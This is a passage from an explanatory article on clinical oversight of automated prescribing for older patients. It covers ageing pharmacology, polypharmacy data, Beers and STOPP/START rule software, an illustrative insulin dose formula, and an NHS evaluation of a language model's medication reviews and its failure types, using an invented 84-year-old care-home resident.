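# Clinical oversight of automated prescribing for older patients

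## Medicines in old age and the people who check them

Automated prescribing is the use of software to propose, renew or issue orders for medicines. A *proposal* is a change of medicine that the software suggests but nobody has ordered yet. An *order* is an instruction to supply or give a medicine, and it has legal force. A *renewal* repeats an existing prescription without changing the drug or dose. In clinical oversight, doctors, pharmacists and nurses check the software's work before or after a medicine reaches the patient. This oversight matters most for older people, who take the most medicines and are most easily harmed by a mistake.

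### An invented patient

The example throughout is an invented 84-year-old woman who lives in a care home and takes nine medicines. She has dementia, heart failure and an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 35. The eGFR is an estimate, from a blood test, of how many millilitres the kidneys filter each minute, and is around 100 in a healthy young adult.

| Medicine | What it does | Main worry at her age |
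|---|---|---|
| Furosemide | Removes excess fluid | Dehydration, low blood pressure, disturbed salts |
| Ramipril | Relaxes blood vessels, eases the heart's work | Low blood pressure, worse kidney function |
| Bisoprolol | Slows the heart | Slow pulse, low blood pressure |
| Apixaban | Slows blood clotting | Bleeding, especially after a fall |
| Sertraline | Treats depression and anxiety | Low sodium, falls |
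| Oxycodone | Relieves strong pain (an opioid) | Drowsiness, constipation |
| Oxybutynin | Calms an overactive bladder | Confusion, constipation |
| Paracetamol | Relieves mild pain | Little at a suitable dose |
| Omeprazole | Reduces stomach acid | Little in the short term |

An older woman has become agitated, and software proposes lorazepam at night. Lorazepam, like diazepam, is a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. Benzodiazepines appear on published lists of potentially inappropriate medicines, meaning drugs whose risks usually outweigh their benefits in an older person. To judge whether she is an exception, a clinician needs to know how her body will process the drug and how it will affect her.

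### What ageing changes

Kidney filtration falls by about 1 mL a minute each year after 40, even in people without kidney disease, according to *Advanced Drug Delivery Strategies in Geriatric Patients with Polypharmacy*. Someone who filtered 100 mL a minute at 40 would filter about 56 at 84, so the invented patient's 35 is well below what age alone would explain. Even 35 may be too high. Laboratories usually estimate filtration from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and a frail woman with little muscle makes little of it, so her blood test can make her kidneys look healthier than they are. *Individualizing Perioperative Analgesia* raises this problem for older surgical patients. Drugs that leave through the kidneys build up in her unless someone lowers the dose.

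Body composition shifts too. Fat makes up about 40% of the body in women over 70 and 25% in men, against 15–20% in young adults, as Lauretani, Testa and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults*, report in their review of drug harm in old age. Body water shrinks over the same years. A drug that dissolves in water reaches a higher peak in the blood, while a drug that dissolves in fat, as benzodiazepines do, spreads further into the tissues and takes longer to come out again. The relation is simple:

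half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution ÷ clearance

The volume of distribution is the apparent space through which a drug spreads, and clearance is the rate at which the body removes it. If a sedative has a half-life of 12 hours in a young adult, its half-life would be 27 hours in an older patient whose volume of distribution is 50% larger and whose clearance is a third lower. At the next bedtime, a quarter of the previous night's dose would remain in the young adult, compared with more than half in the older patient, who then takes another tablet.

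The liver accounts for part of that lost clearance. Lauretani and colleagues estimate that with age it loses 20–40% of its mass and 40–60% of its blood flow, and that the activity of the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down a large share of common drugs, falls by up to 30% after age 70. Glucuronidation, in which the liver attaches a sugar-like molecule to the drug, declines relatively little with age. The body clears lorazepam mainly this way, which gives it a real but limited advantage over diazepam, because slow removal is only one of the problems with sedatives in old age.

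An older brain also reacts more strongly to a given concentration of a sedative, an opioid, an antipsychotic or an anticholinergic (a drug that blocks the chemical messenger acetylcholine, as oxybutynin does). Lauretani and colleagues attribute this to a leakier blood-brain barrier, a smaller reserve of acetylcholine and changes in other messengers. Delirium and falls can follow doses that would be modest for a younger patient. A check of kidney and liver function alone could therefore wrongly approve lorazepam for the invented patient.

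Balance and blood pressure deserve the same attention. When anyone stands up, blood drops into the legs, and the body responds by speeding the heart and tightening the blood vessels. That reflex weakens with age. In the invented patient, bisoprolol also holds the heart rate down, ramipril keeps the vessels relaxed and furosemide leaves less fluid in circulation. *Frailty, Inflammaging, and Polypharmacy as Interacting Determinants of Falls in Older Women* lists slowed reactions and poorer postural responses among the drug effects that older people feel more strongly. A sedated woman who gets up at three in the morning to use the toilet faces all of these effects at once, and because she takes an anticoagulant, a fall could cause serious bleeding.

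### How many medicines, and how much harm

Polypharmacy means taking many medicines at once. Most researchers set the threshold at five, but this is a convention. *Appropriateness over Numbers* cites a systematic review that found 138 definitions in 110 studies, with thresholds ranging from two to eleven drugs. A person with heart failure may need four or five drugs for the heart alone, so a high count is a reason to review the prescriptions but does not by itself show that any are inappropriate.

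More than 40% of 70-year-olds in England received more than five different medicines, according to the University of Liverpool's *Study of 5.8 billion medicines dispensed in England exposes stark health inequalities* (2026), which draws on dispensing records for 52.6 million people from late 2019 to the end of 2024. Health Innovation East Midlands, a regional NHS improvement body, counts more than 765,000 people aged 65 and over in England who take ten or more medicines, and expects that number to exceed 1.1 million by 2035 if nothing changes.

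Prescribing is especially heavy in care homes. The NHS Business Services Authority's *New insights into NHS prescribing for care home patients* (2025) estimates that about 331,000 residents aged 65 and over received NHS prescriptions in an average month of 2024/25. They received more medicines linked to falls, and more with anticholinergic effects, than people of 65 and over living elsewhere. Later figures from the same authority, reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Care home prescribing increases over four years, NHS data show* (2026), give an average of 6.8 medicines per resident. About 22% of residents were on ten or more, up from 19% four years earlier, while the share on three or more that raise the risk of falling was unchanged at 24%. *Regular Medications Administered to Older Adults in Aged Care Facilities* reports a higher figure for Australian residents, a median of eight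 regular medicines a day. The invented patient's nine medicines are above average but not unusual, and lorazepam would be her tenth.

Drug harm is harder to count than tablets because someone has to judge whether a drug caused it. Cahir, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse drug reactions in an ageing PopulaTion (ADAPT) study*, were unusually careful about this. They screened 3,760 emergency admissions of people aged 65 and over at one large Irish hospital in 2016–17, checked each patient's medicines against several sources, and had two reviewers judge every suspected case. They linked 377 admissions, one in ten, to an adverse drug reaction. Their headline figure of 71% preventable combines the 11% of cases they judged definitely preventable with the 60% they judged possibly preventable. Diuretics, most often furosemide, were involved in 32% of the reactions, and ramipril's class in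 30%. Bisoprolol was the beta-blocker most often involved, and the invented patient takes it along with furosemide and ramipril.

Most adverse drug reactions in older people do not lead to a hospital visit. In *Adverse drug reactions and associated patient characteristics in older community-dwelling adults*, researchers followed 592 Irish general-practice patients aged 70 and over for six years. About 27% had at least one reaction, and 89% of the reactions were mild. Even so, Americans aged 65 and over make more than 600,000 emergency visits a year for harm from medicines, according to the CDC's *Medication Safety Basics* (2024).

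Age itself contributes less to medication-related admissions than one might think. Munshi, Ni Sheachnasaigh and colleagues (2026), in *The association between age and medication-related hospital admission in adults*, pooled twelve studies and found that an admission was 1.64 times as likely to be medication-related when the patient was 65 or over. They rated the certainty of this estimate very low. Lauretani and colleagues cite a sevenfold risk of hospital treatment for drug harm. Much of the gap is probably because the sevenfold figure is a risk per person and the 1.64 is a risk per admission, and older people have more admissions of every kind. In the Irish hospital sample, where everyone was over 65, the older patients were slightly less likely to be there because of a drug after Cahir and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Frailty raised the odds about two and a half times. A rule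 based on age alone is therefore crude, and the invented patient's frailty, kidneys and medicine list are better reasons for caution than being 84.

### What could be making her agitated

Agitation in dementia is a symptom, and lorazepam treats none of its common physical causes. Four deserve a look before anyone sedates her.

She may be in pain. She takes oxycodone and paracetamol, so somebody once thought she was. A person with dementia may shout or push people away when in pain because she can't describe it. She may have an infection, perhaps of the chest or urinary tract, which in someone this frail can cause confusion well before a fever. She may also be constipated, since oxycodone and oxybutynin both slow the bowel.

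Another medicine may be responsible instead. Oxybutynin is the most obvious candidate, since anticholinergic drugs can bring on delirium, a sudden and fluctuating confusion with a physical cause. Oxycodone can also cause delirium. Sertraline and furosemide can each lower sodium in the blood, which also causes confusion, and in the Irish hospital study, disturbances of salts and fluid made up about half of the reactions to sertraline's broad drug class. Lauretani and colleagues point out that clinicians frequently miss delirium in patients who already have dementia, although it generally responds to treatment once recognised.

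If oxybutynin is the cause, adding lorazepam would create what geriatricians call a prescribing cascade, in which a prescriber mistakes a drug's side effect for a new problem and prescribes another drug to treat it. The sedative might seem to work because she would be quieter, but the original cause would still be there and staff would be less likely to notice it.

### From prescriber to bedside

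An order for lorazepam would normally involve several people. Care-home staff ring the surgery, a general practitioner (GP) or another qualified prescriber decides whether to prescribe it and signs the prescription, a pharmacist checks the prescription and supplies the tablets, and a nurse or care worker gives one at bedtime. The Royal College of Nursing advises that, for the patient's safety, different professionals should normally prescribe, supply and give a medicine.

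The prescriber is best placed to ask whether she needs the drug at all. A GP can examine her, order a urine or blood test, and stop the oxybutynin instead. The General Medical Council's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* requires UK doctors who prescribe on another health professional's proposal to be satisfied that the patient needs the medicine and that it suits her, and to have enough information to prescribe safely. They remain responsible for the steps taken to make sure. A GP who agrees over the telephone at the end of a long surgery has much less information than an examination would give.

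A pharmacist can compare a prescription with the patient's other medicines. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *PRP Support Tool Profile Check*, a regulator's checklist, has pharmacists look for duplicate treatments, unsafe doses, allergies, contraindications, interactions and a suitable monitoring plan. The invented patient's pharmacist should notice that she takes lorazepam with oxycodone, but probably won't notice her constipation, because the pharmacist may never have met her and may not have her notes or kidney results.

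Pharmacists at a Malaysian public hospital proposed changes equal to 3.3% of 357,760 electronic prescriptions in a year, and prescribers accepted 95.5% of those proposals, according to *Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards*. How many problems pharmacists find depends on how they work. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists at a Chinese centre for intravenous medicines rechecked two batches of nearly 40,000 prescriptions that review software had already approved. They found 0.24% improper in the control batch and 1% in the batch they handled under a new, pharmacist-led routine. Hospital infusions differ greatly from care-home tablets, but the results show that pharmacists can find improper prescriptions that software has approved.

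The nurse or care worker is the last person to check the medicines and sees the most of the patient. They know whether she was drowsy at supper, whether she is steady on her feet, and when she last opened her bowels. They can hold back a dose and ring the surgery, but they are not there to choose the treatment. *Professional guidance on the administration of medicines in healthcare settings* (Royal Pharmaceutical Society and Royal College of Nursing, 2019) does not cover the choice of medicine.

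Nobody should rely too heavily on these later checks. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, a Japanese study, reports that among errors that could have caused harm but didn't, staff intercepted 12% before the patient received the drug. Including the 166 errors that did injure someone, staff caught 23 of 352, or under 7%. The wards were psychiatric and not all the patients were old, so the figure doesn't apply directly to an English care home, but it does suggest that a bad order, once issued, tends to reach the patient.

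### Four degrees of automation

Software can enter this chain at different points, and the consequences depend on which human decision it replaces. Four degrees cover the possibilities:

1. Software advises, and a clinician writes any order.
2. Software drafts an order, and a clinician signs or rejects it.
3. Software issues the order, and a clinician reviews it later, either in every case or in a sample.
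4. Software issues the order alone, with no routine review by a clinician.

*Decision support* is advice that leaves the decision to the clinician. *Optimising prescribing in older adults with multimorbidity and polypharmacy in primary care* (Jungo, Ansorg and colleagues, 2023) tested such a system with 43 Swiss GPs. In the intervention group, the GPs checked the imported records, ran the software's medication review, chose which recommendations to take up and then discussed them with the patient. On average they carried out one recommendation per patient. Language models can also give this kind of advice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), one read patients' past records and proposed interventions, which an expert clinician then graded. For the invented patient, the system would suggest lorazepam on the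 GP's screen, and the drug would be prescribed only if the GP acted on the suggestion.

A drafted order looks like a small step beyond that. The drug, dose, quantity and directions are already filled in, and the GP only has to sign. This has a human precedent in the UK, where physician associates and anaesthesia associates cannot prescribe but may propose a medicine for an authorised prescriber to review and sign, according to the General Medical Council. Signing is a *prior review*, a check before the proposal becomes an order, and its value depends on how much attention the signer gives it. Approving a draft on the screen with one click is easier than disagreeing with it.

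In *autonomous prescribing*, software issues an order that no clinician has checked beforehand. A GP may still check the order afterwards, which is called *later review*. If the software orders lorazepam for the invented patient on Monday and the GP reviews the order on Thursday, she could already have taken it for three nights. The GP can stop the fourth tablet but can't undo a fall on the second night. Without later review, her safety on the prescribing side depends on *escalation*, in which the software passes a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. Escalation helps only if the software identifies her case as difficult. If it doesn't, the first person to question the order would be the pharmacist or, failing that, the care worker giving her the tablet.

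Renewals go through the same four degrees, and they are the natural place to start automating because nothing changes. But the General Medical Council still requires any repeat that a doctor proposes or signs to be safe and appropriate. For example, the invented patient's oxybutynin may be the reason she is agitated, but as a routine repeat it may attract less attention than the lorazepam, which would be new.

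## Rules and dose formulas that propose a change

Before language models, prescribing software mostly worked in one of two ways. A rule system compares a patient's record with conditions that experts have written down, and displays a proposal when they match. A dose formula starts from a drug the patient already takes and calculates the next dose from recent measurements. Both depend on what somebody has typed into the record, and in both a programmer can trace a proposal to the line of code that produced it.

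### From a printed list to a coded test

Most rule systems for older patients start from one of two lists. Mark Beers, an American doctor, and his colleagues drew up the first in 1991 for nursing-home residents. The American Geriatrics Society now maintains it, and the latest full edition is *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria® for potentially inappropriate medication* (2023). This edition has five parts: drugs to avoid in most older people, drugs to avoid with particular diseases, drugs to use with caution, harmful pairs of drugs, and drugs whose dose depends on kidney function. The criteria apply from age 65, except in hospice and end-of-life care. The panel that wrote them calls them "a blunt instrument" and asks clinicians not to use them punitively.

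The 2023 Beers Criteria appear to be still current, since the American Geriatrics Society's late-summer newsletter (2026) mentions no new edition. An update was due in 2026, according to *Marking 35 Years of the Beers Criteria* (2026) from PharMerica, a US pharmacy company. Firebaugh (2026), in *Medications-Beers Criteria*, also describes a three-year cycle, although the last two editions, in 2019 and 2023, each took four years. The main addition since 2023 is a companion list of safer treatments, announced in the American Geriatrics Society's *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025). Prescribers needed the list because a warning to avoid a drug leaves the patient's symptom untreated.

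The European list has two parts. STOPP (Screening Tool of Older Persons' Prescriptions) covers drugs to reconsider, and START (Screening Tool to Alert to Right Treatment) covers useful drugs that a patient isn't getting. Version 3 has 133 STOPP and 57 START criteria (O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues, 2023, *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people*), up from a total of 87 in the first version in 2008. O'Mahony and colleagues consider software highly desirable because nobody can remember 190 criteria during a consultation.

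Digoxin, a heart drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, shows how a programmer converts a criterion. STOPP now counts it as potentially inappropriate at 125 micrograms a day or more, for longer than 90 days, in someone with an eGFR below 30, according to Dalleur, Sibille and colleagues (2025), in *Improving usability of the STOPP/START version 3 criteria*. That becomes four tests:

1. The current medicine list contains the code for digoxin.
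2. The tablet strength multiplied by the number of tablets a day comes to at least 125 micrograms.
3. The start date is more than 90 days ago.
4. The most recent eGFR is below 30.

If all four are true, the software proposes stopping or reducing the drug. If the eGFR is 31, it proposes nothing. The American list, the 2023 AGS Beers Criteria, differs slightly in advising against doses *above* 125 micrograms. A dose of exactly 125 micrograms meets the European dose condition but not the American one, so a programmer coding the European rule who types "greater than" instead of "at least" changes the advice for everyone on that dose.

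Exceptions are harder to program than thresholds. The Beers panel advises against benzodiazepines such as lorazepam but accepts that they may be appropriate for conditions including seizures, alcohol withdrawal and severe generalised anxiety. The software therefore has to check the patient's diagnoses before proposing a change. Generalised anxiety has a code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, but the code doesn't record severity. The programmer can exempt either everyone with the diagnosis, including patients with mild anxiety, or no one with it.

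*Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* describes how a team met several such problems when it built an earlier set of STOPP rules into a record system. The team could express most of the rules, but it had to devise its own diagnosis codes because the published criteria had none, and it dropped several rules because the software could not reach the data. The Beers list is easier to automate. *Use of an Electronic Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care* estimates that 67% of STOPP criteria need clinical information beyond the prescription, compared with 31% of Beers criteria.

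Even the wording of a criterion can be uncertain. Dalleur and colleagues compared two supplementary files to the version 3 paper and found differences in 49 of the 133 STOPP criteria, 17 of which could change how a clinician applies them. One criterion had a time limit of 12 months in one file and six months in the other. Two companies could therefore work carefully from the same paper and sell software that gives different advice.

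The choice of list also affects how many patients are flagged. *Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use Among Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* applied the 2023 versions of both lists to the same 44 memory-clinic patients. The Beers criteria flagged 21 of them and STOPP flagged 12. The sample is small, but the gap is a reason to treat a flag as a prompt for a clinician to review the prescription, not as a finding of bad prescribing.

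### STRIPA, from data entry to the printed report

STRIPA is a web program that applies version 2 of STOPP/START and supports a Dutch method called the Systematic Tool to Reduce Inappropriate Prescribing. Researchers used it in two European trials, OPERAM in hospitals in four countries and OPTICA with Swiss GPs. *Intervention protocol* (Crowley, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2020) describes the hospital procedure in enough detail to follow a patient through it.

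Before using the computer, a trained pharmacist, doctor or nurse asks the patient, or a relative if the patient has cognitive impairment, eleven questions about what the patient actually takes. The questions cover missed doses, side effects, herbal remedies, drugs borrowed from family and drugs that are no longer prescribed. The researcher then checks the answers against at least one other source, preferably the pharmacy's or GP's list.

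The user then enters diagnoses as ICD-10 codes and medicines as codes from the international Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) drug classification. Next, the user ticks boxes for symptoms such as constipation and dizziness, and adds blood results, blood pressure, weight and vaccinations. The user types allergies and past drug reactions as free text, which a rule can't easily test.

The analysis has six steps:

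1. **Match each drug to a diagnosis.** The user drags the drug across the screen to the condition it treats. A drug with no matching condition goes under R69, the ICD-10 code for unknown causes of illness.
2. **Look for missing treatment.** The software runs the START rules. The user accepts or rejects each suggestion and, on accepting one, picks a specific drug and dose from a menu.
3. **Look for excessive treatment.** The software runs the STOPP rules on the whole list, including anything added in step 2. Drugs under R69 count as possible overtreatment.
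4. **Link symptoms to drugs.** The user can record a symptom as a side effect and then keep, stop or adjust the drug responsible.
5. **Check for interactions.**
6. **Check doses** against the patient's eGFR, using a Dutch drug database.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is sensible. Crowley and colleagues give the example of a patient with heart failure for whom a START rule proposes an ACE inhibitor, the class that includes ramipril. If her potassium is already high, a STOPP rule then flags the drug, and the user can remove it before anyone else sees it.

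The software produces a report that lists drugs to stop in red, drugs to start in green and adjusted drugs in italics. The user can add comments to persuade the prescriber. A research doctor and a pharmacist then discuss the printed report with the hospital physician, with input from the patient. A second report goes to the GP on discharge. Everything in the first report is a proposal, and a printed disclaimer states that the software does not replace clinical judgement.

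Jungo, Rozsnyai and colleagues (2019) explain in *‘Optimising PharmacoTherapy In the multimorbid elderly in primary CAre’ (OPTICA)* that the GP version of the software imports most of the data from the practice's own records. The GP still has to drag each drug to its diagnosis.

In both versions, people establish what the patient takes and why, decide whether a symptom is a side effect, and discard bad suggestions. O'Mahony and colleagues report that trained reviewers in OPERAM judged more than half of the software's STOPP and START recommendations not clinically relevant to the patient.

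### Adjusting an insulin dose

Dose formulas have a narrower scope than rules. Insulin is the usual example because its effect can be measured as a blood glucose level. Hospital systems such as the Austrian GlucoTab calculate insulin doses for nurses and doctors to confirm.

The invented patient has no diabetes, but suppose her neighbour in the care home does and takes 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. Once a week, software applies this rule to the neighbour's last three glucose results from before breakfast, in millimoles per litre. The numbers are made up to show the mechanism and are not treatment advice.

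| Readings before breakfast | Next dose |
|---|---|
| Any reading below 5 | 20% lower, and a message to the GP |
| Otherwise, middle reading below 7 | 10% lower |
| Otherwise, middle reading from 7 to 12 | No change |
| Otherwise, middle reading above 12 | 10% higher |

The software can raise the dose by no more than two units at a time, and it can't go above 30 units without a clinician. It stops calculating and escalates the case if a reading is missing, if the resident is vomiting or hardly eating, or if she has started a steroid, which raises glucose. The weekly interval gives each new dose time to take full effect, which takes several days with long-acting insulin.

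In the first week the readings are 13.1, 12.6 and 14.0. The middle value is 13.1, so the dose rises to 22 units. A week later the readings are 8.9, 4.6 and 9.4. The middle value, 8.9, would alone leave the dose unchanged, but the reading of 4.6 takes priority because low glucose can cause confusion, falls and unconsciousness. The new dose is 80% of 22, which rounds to 18 units, and the GP gets a message.

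A dose formula can harm a resident even if a computer follows it perfectly. With sliding-scale insulin, for example, staff measure glucose and give short-acting insulin according to a chart. The 2023 Beers criteria advise against relying on this method without any long-acting insulin, because it carries a higher risk of low glucose and does not control high glucose any better.

Even so, a good insulin formula solves an easier problem than any software that proposes a new drug. A clinician has already decided that the neighbour needs insulin, so the software only has to choose a dose within a narrow range, and the next few mornings' readings will reveal a bad choice. Proposing lorazepam for the invented patient has none of these advantages. The software has to choose among dozens of drugs or no drug at all, and a quiet night doesn't prove that it chose correctly, because she would be quiet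 whether she was comfortable or oversedated.

### Running the rules on the invented patient

With a complete record, rules from the two lists would produce a fair number of proposals for her.

| Medicine or condition | Likely proposal | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Oxybutynin | Stop it, because it is strongly anticholinergic and she has dementia | A coded diagnosis of dementia |
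| Lorazepam (proposed) | Do not start it | Her age and the drug's code |
| Oxycodone | Add a laxative | A complete medicine list |
| Oxycodone, sertraline, oxybutynin | Reconsider each one if she has been falling | A coded history of falls |
| Omeprazole | Review long-term use | Start date, dose and reason for treatment |
| Heart failure | Consider adding spironolactone | An eGFR above 30 |

The oxybutynin proposal is the most useful because oxybutynin may be causing the agitation. The laxative may also help, since constipation is another possible cause and none of her nine medicines treats it. Neither rule is about agitation, so a clinician scanning the list only for something to calm her could easily miss both.

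The form of a criterion affects when software can apply it. For lorazepam, the Beers advice applies from the first tablet. STOPP has five separate criteria for benzodiazepines, in its sections on the brain, the lungs and falls, and one of the new ones concerns use for two weeks or more for sleep problems. Software can't apply that criterion on the first night unless the programmer has made it check how long the prescriber *intends* to continue. Dalleur and colleagues regrouped the 133 STOPP criteria under 58 headings, mostly drugs and drug classes, so a clinician can find everything about benzodiazepines in one row. They describe the table as a step towards building software.

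Rules can propose adding a medicine, such as spironolactone. It is an established treatment for heart failure, and the patient's eGFR of 35 is above the minimum in the START criterion. But spironolactone and ramipril both raise potassium, particularly when kidney function is poor, and hers may be worse than the blood test suggests, so a GP might reasonably decline to prescribe spironolactone.

Furosemide would attract less attention than one might expect, because O'Mahony and colleagues' panel considered and rejected a criterion against drugs of its type in people who fall repeatedly. Yet diuretics were among the drugs most often involved in the adverse reactions in the Irish hospital study, so a drug can cause harm without triggering a rule.

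### How a symptom-driven protocol creates a cascade

Suppose the care home's software works from symptoms instead. Staff record that she is agitated on three nights. The protocol confirms that they have tried reassurance and a quieter room, finds no allergy and no existing benzodiazepine, and proposes a small dose of lorazepam at bedtime. Every step runs correctly, but none of them checks whether one of her nine medicines could be causing the agitation.

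If oxybutynin is the cause, lorazepam would extend a prescribing cascade that may have started with furosemide. Furosemide makes people pass more urine, and someone may have mistaken her frequent trips to the toilet for an overactive bladder and prescribed oxybutynin, which then confused her. Lorazepam can make a person with dementia more confused and, occasionally, more agitated, and the next proposal might be an antipsychotic. Each prescription looks reasonable to someone who considers only the latest symptom, so a cascade can go unnoticed through several reviews.

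Some cascades are good practice. The laxative in the table above would treat a side effect of oxycodone, and STOPP lists leaving it out as a fault. She may still need oxycodone for pain, whereas she could probably manage without oxybutynin. Software therefore can't simply forbid treating one drug's side effects with another, and somebody has to judge whether the first drug is still worth taking.

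A program can at least prompt the user to consider a drug as the cause, for example by comparing dates. If a drug that can cause confusion was started, or its dose raised, in the weeks before the agitation began, the software proposes reviewing that drug first. Some programs collect part of the information this requires. Medinspector, a review program for German pharmacies, records the start date of each medicine and checks current symptoms against known side effects (Maierhöfer, Waltering and colleagues, 2022, *Decision support software-guided medication reviews in elderly patients with polypharmacy*). But comparing dates would miss oxybutynin as a possible cause in a patient who tolerated it for two years and became confused only as her dementia advanced. STRIPA's fourth step leaves the user to link symptoms to drugs, which works better in such cases but depends on the user thinking of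 the link.

A simpler safeguard is to run the avoidance rules on the protocol's proposal before anyone sees it, as STRIPA does with its START suggestions. The Beers criteria would then rule out lorazepam. This check wouldn't find the right explanation for the patient's problem, so the software should also display the oxybutynin warning and pass the case to the GP.

### What a faulty record does to a proposal

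All of this depends on a good patient record. If the software had only the diagnoses given so far for the invented patient (dementia, heart failure and poor kidney function), it would match furosemide, ramipril and bisoprolol to heart failure but the other six medicines to nothing. STRIPA would then put all six, including apixaban, under R69 as possible overtreatment.

She most likely takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat or an earlier blood clot. If nobody has coded that reason, a rule against drugs without an indication would propose stopping the medicine that protects her from a stroke. The same rule could propose stopping omeprazole, which may look like a leftover from an old bout of indigestion but could be protecting her stomach from bleeding while she takes apixaban and sertraline. The rule is sound in both cases, but the software has applied it as if a drug with no recorded reason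 had no reason at all.

Missing diagnoses also hide real problems. If her dementia is described in a hospital letter but has no code in the GP's system, the oxybutynin rule never completes and no warning appears. The 2023 Beers panel acknowledges that its criteria are hard to apply where diagnoses, reasons for prescribing or kidney results are unavailable. *Potentially Inappropriate Medications and Potential Prescribing Omissions in Elderly Patients*, a Portuguese study of long-term care, cites earlier work showing that with too little clinical information, STOPP flags too many drugs and START misses too many omissions. This is to be expected, because a drug can look unjustified when the diagnosis that justifies it is missing, and START cannot detect an untreated disease that is not recorded.

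Pharmacies and care homes are especially likely to lack the patient information these rules need. In *Evaluation of Beers Criteria Implementation in the Community Pharmacy Setting*, half of the potentially inappropriate drugs or drug classes dispensed were in the Beers table that requires a diagnosis, which pharmacists often don't have. Maierhöfer and colleagues expected the same problem in German pharmacies, so they reduced the score for a missing indication from three points to one on the scale they use to rate prescribing. In *Impact of potentially inappropriate psychotropic medicines on falls among older adults*, a study of 23 Australian care homes, researchers applied only the Beers entries for drugs acting on the brain, partly because their data did not fully capture diagnoses and laboratory values. That was reasonable for a study, but a care home that bought software with the same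 restriction would need to know which checks were missing.

The medicine list is often wrong. Crowley and colleagues cite research in which structured questioning found discrepancies in the lists of up to 92% of patients entering hospital. Many of these discrepancies may have been trivial, but the figure is a reason to doubt software that treats a single list as fact. Records also go out of date between export and use. In the Swiss GP trial, Jungo, Rozsnyai and colleagues let doctors skip names on the recruitment lists partly because some patients might have changed doctor or died since the last export.

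An outdated medication list can mislead by including drugs the patient no longer takes or omitting drugs she does take. If a hospital stopped the invented patient's ramipril last month but the GP's list still includes it, a START rule that checks for a missing ACE inhibitor will propose nothing. If a continence clinic supplies her oxybutynin and the GP's system has no entry for it, the system won't show the most useful warning in her case.

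Dose formulas have the same weakness, and their limits don't remove it. Suppose the hospital cut the neighbour's insulin from 20 units to 14 and nobody updated the care home's software. Her glucose is a little high, so the formula adds 10% to the recorded 20 and proposes 22. This looks like a cautious rise of two units on the screen, but it would raise her actual dose by eight units, or 57%, in one evening.

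## Language models that review an older patient's medicines

A language model can propose changes to a patient's medicines without anyone first writing a rule for each change. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it produces answers one word or part of a word at a time. Given a patient's record and an instruction to review the medicines, it lists problems and writes a plan. It can combine facts that no rule connects. However, nobody can trace a proposal to a line of code, and the same record can produce different advice each time.

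### From a record to a plan

Normand and colleagues published the full instructions for the system they tested on NHS records, so readers can follow a patient through it. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It could not look anything up in the British National Formulary (the standard UK drug reference) or in clinical guidelines, so it relied entirely on its training.

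1. Ordinary software turns the coded record into a text in date order, with diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays.
2. The model scans this text for urgent dangers and describes the patient's current condition.
3. It checks the active medicines for drug interactions, conflicts with diseases, unsuitable doses, missing protective drugs, missing monitoring, allergies and personal risks such as age.
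4. It lists each problem with dated evidence from the record and marks whether the problem needs action.
5. It writes a plan for the most important problems and estimates, from 0 to 1, the probability that the patient needs a change.

For the invented patient, a good answer would list oxybutynin as a problem, cite her dementia as evidence, suggest that the drug might explain her agitation, and propose stopping it before anyone adds lorazepam. A model that could read letters and notes might also find the reason she takes omeprazole. *RxReduce*, which describes a language-model agent for stopping drugs in omeprazole's class, explains that the reasons for prescriptions are often scattered through a patient's notes, and that a review can mean scanning hundreds of pages. The NHS study couldn't test this ability because its records contained no free-text clinical notes.

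The instructions also required firm proposals. "Stop diltiazem" counted as an intervention, but "review cardiac medications" did not, nor did referring the patient to a specialist without stating what needed to happen. Normand and colleagues wanted to prevent the model from just telling everyone to see a doctor. They accept that this requirement may have made the model overconfident.

### The test in Cheshire and Merseyside

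The researchers had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in north-west England. They chose three groups of 100 patients from a test set of 200,000. The first group matched at least one prescribing safety indicator, a coded rule for a known hazard such as an antipsychotic in dementia. The second matched no indicator but resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP activity. The third also matched no indicator, and the model had flagged half of these patients as needing a change. The researchers removed 23 patients with poor data. The remaining 277 included younger adults as well as older ones.

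One experienced clinician, who had not helped build the system, reviewed every patient with the model's answer on the screen. The clinician marked each listed problem as right or wrong, added any that the model had missed, and judged the plan. The researchers had first hoped to get the correct answers from the records, but the codes were useless for this because the rate of medicine changes in the following three months was almost the same after reviews coded as finding a problem (30.8%) as after reviews coded as finding none (30.2%).

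The clinician found that 206 patients had a problem that needed action, and the model had flagged all of them, a sensitivity of 100%. Of the 71 patients with no such problem, the model did not flag 59, a specificity of 83.1%.

The model did much worse at proposing what to do. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of the 206 patients who had one. Its plan for those 121 was right for 71, partly right for 46 and wrong for four. Adding the 59 patients whom it correctly left alone gives 130 fully correct answers out of 277, or 46.9%. This figure overstates how well the model handled problems, because nearly half of the correct answers were for patients who needed nothing. Among patients with a problem, the model got everything right in 34%.

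In each of the other 85 patients with a problem, the model identified at least one real problem. For 57 of them it also listed false ones, and for 28 it listed only real problems but missed some. A GP using the system would more often have to cross out a false problem than think of a missing one, and crossing out is easier.

### What went wrong

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

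| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages it |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines in a frail woman of 80 |
| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril, prescribed together to make up one dose, as a duplicate |
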